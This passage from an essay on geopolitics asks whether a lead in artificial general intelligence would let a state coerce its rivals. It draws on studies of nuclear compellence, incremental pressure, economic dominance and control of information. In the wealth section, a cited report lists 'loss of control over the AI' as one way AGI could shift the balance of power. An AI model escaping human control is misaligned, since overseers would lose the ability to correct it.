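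A lead could also provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. China would be acting while it still had a chance of success.

### How often threats by nuclear states have worked

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. Their dataset contains 210 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if it did not get it. Several threats came from more than one state, so the dataset has 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful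 only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this standard, the ultimatum before the 1991 Gulf War failed, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive it out.

| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

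Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for the balance of conventional power, the stakes, past conflicts between the two states and shows of force during the crisis. The gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant, so they conclude that nuclear weapons make little difference to coercion rather than harming it. The result held when they counted warheads instead of possession, and when they counted partial concessions or minor fighting as success. In 1968 the United States could not make North Korea release the captured ship *Pueblo*, and in 1982 Britain could not make Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, leave the Falklands without a war.

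Nuclear threats often fail to make a rival give in. One explanation is that nuclear weapons are better suited to punishing a rival than to seizing something from it. Most demands concern things such as territory or hostages, which a nuclear weapon may destroy. A challenger could still threaten to use one as punishment, but doing so would bring such severe condemnation and sanctions, and make so many new enemies, that few targets believe the threat.

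Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation does not carry over well to AI, because autonomous forces could seize territory without destroying a city. If so, AI superiority would add to the kind of power they think makes coercion work, at least against a state that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Critics have also questioned the statistics. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that strong states may ask for more. If a strong state demands 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, a weak state demands 30 per cent, and each gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains 45 per cent on average and the weak one 15. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this by showing that a smaller share of nuclear states' demands were high-stakes ones, concerning territory or leadership (51 per cent, against 72 per cent for other states), though that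 does not measure how much of a territory each state asked for. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a scholarly discussion of the book, Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place, which may distort the comparison. He also questions how the book decides which state was the challenger, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

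Matthew Kroenig found nearly the opposite, that in crises between nuclear-armed states the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He defends this finding in Duck of Minerva. But his data include many crises in which nobody made a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann give the example of the Congo in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers used American transport aircraft to rescue hostages. The data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow.

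Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, think both sides have tested the wrong thing, because most nuclear states that make a threat never mention their nuclear weapons. Only six of the 50 cases they count in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat. They searched for every case since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, however vague, and found ten. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They leave out the Berlin blockade because they class the American threat as deterrence.

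Governments take an opponent's known strength into account before they enter a crisis, so those still standing firm late in a crisis tend to be well matched. A weapon the target did not know about can't have influenced its earlier choices, so its appearance should give the owner a real advantage. Japan did not know that the United States had atomic bombs until one destroyed Hiroshima, and a secret AI weapon might have a similar effect. The analogy is limited because Japan was already losing the war and could not retaliate, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima. The leading state would also have to reveal its AI weapon to frighten its rival, and the rival would then know what it had to counter.

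Neither dataset provides much evidence about 1945 to 1949. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear states includes no American threat before 1964. The United States apparently made little use of open coercion while it had a nuclear monopoly, so the period is better evidence of what a democratic government is willing to demand than of what the Soviet Union would have refused.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in their paper on the AI race that AGI might let states make binding commitments, which would make threats more believable and create new opportunities for coercion. A government could hand a threat to a system that nobody could call off, and the target could no longer hope that the government was bluffing. But the target could bind itself to retaliate in the same way, and if each side committed itself before learning what the other had done, neither could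 prevent a war.

### Pressure in small steps

A leader that can't force one large concession might win many small ones. In the arithmetic above, the rival accepts a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep something worth 10. Suppose the leader takes it in 20 equal pieces. Each piece is worth 0.5, so the rival will accept only a 0.5 per cent risk to keep it. If resisting carries a 1 per cent risk each time, the rival gives up all 20 pieces.

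China has used this approach in the South China Sea. From late 2013 it turned seven disputed reefs into artificial islands within about two years, and it later put missiles on some of them. No other country thought any single step was worth going to war over. AI could make many more such steps possible. The leader could disable a rival's satellites for an hour, sink its unmanned vessels, shut a port by hacking or help a neighbour retake a disputed valley. If only machines were lost, each incident would seem even less worth fighting over. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cared, but he sees nothing especially new in that.

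The rival can respond by refusing to treat each piece separately. During the Cold War the Western powers kept a garrison of about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, which could not have held the city but would have made any attack on it an attack on three nuclear-armed alliance members. A rival can also take small steps of its own. At the pace China set in the South China Sea, a state with a seven-month AI lead would have time for only a few steps. Gradual pressure could achieve a great deal if the lead were long, or if the rival's rulers feared that resistance would expose their weakness.

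The most dangerous steps would weaken the rival's nuclear forces, for example by tracking its submarines or gaining access to its command networks. None of these steps would look like an attack, and by the time the rival's government decided to resist, they could together have reduced its ability to retaliate.

### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the argument about auctions does not apply to the other 184 members of the United Nations, which produce about two-fifths of the world's output. In 2020 Azerbaijan, which had bought Turkish and Israeli drones, defeated Armenian forces in 44 days and recovered much of the territory around Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon uses this case to show what an early lead in a battlefield technology can achieve against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

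Many of the 184 states without nuclear weapons have nuclear-armed allies, and an attack on Poland or Japan could start a contest with the United States over which side would accept more risk of nuclear war. Others could look for such an ally or build a bomb. The leading state would also have to govern what it conquered. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. Robot police and constant surveillance could greatly reduce the number of soldiers killed in an occupation, which would remove one of the main reasons democracies have ended occupations. These tools would not provide officials whom the population trusted, but a dictatorship might not need those.

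### Wealth and influence

Another reply to Fearon is that the leader might not need its armed forces for any of this. The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, only one of them military: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country that comes second can still catch up.

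RAND calls the economic version of the argument "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI becomes a lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of per cent a year and thinks the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years and China's by 3 per cent, it would end up about 16 times as large as China's. But the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's, as Winter-Levy notes, and the United States has not been able to make Russia leave Ukraine.

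Wealth can also influence a rival, though more slowly. In 1989 the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons, and no enemy had defeated it. Yet it let its Eastern European allies leave its control, and two years later it broke up. Its economy had been falling behind for decades, and its leaders came to think that keeping control cost too much. Mikhail Gorbachev's choices also mattered greatly, so nobody can say that Western wealth caused the result, but it is the clearest case of a nuclear superpower giving up what the United States had failed to obtain between 1945 and 1949. A leader in AI could offer medicines, cheap energy or access to its models, and withhold them from governments that refused to cooperate. This would probably take years to work, so the lead would have to last much longer than the timing rule requires for weapons.

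Control of information is harder to assess. If most people in the world got their news and advice from one country's AI systems, its government could influence elections and public opinion abroad. The Chinese government already limits such influence by blocking foreign services, including American chatbots. Fearon expects the technology to spread, so that individuals and small groups could run effective influence campaigns and destroy trust in every government. The leading state's own population would also be exposed to these campaigns, and an open society might suffer more than a closed one.
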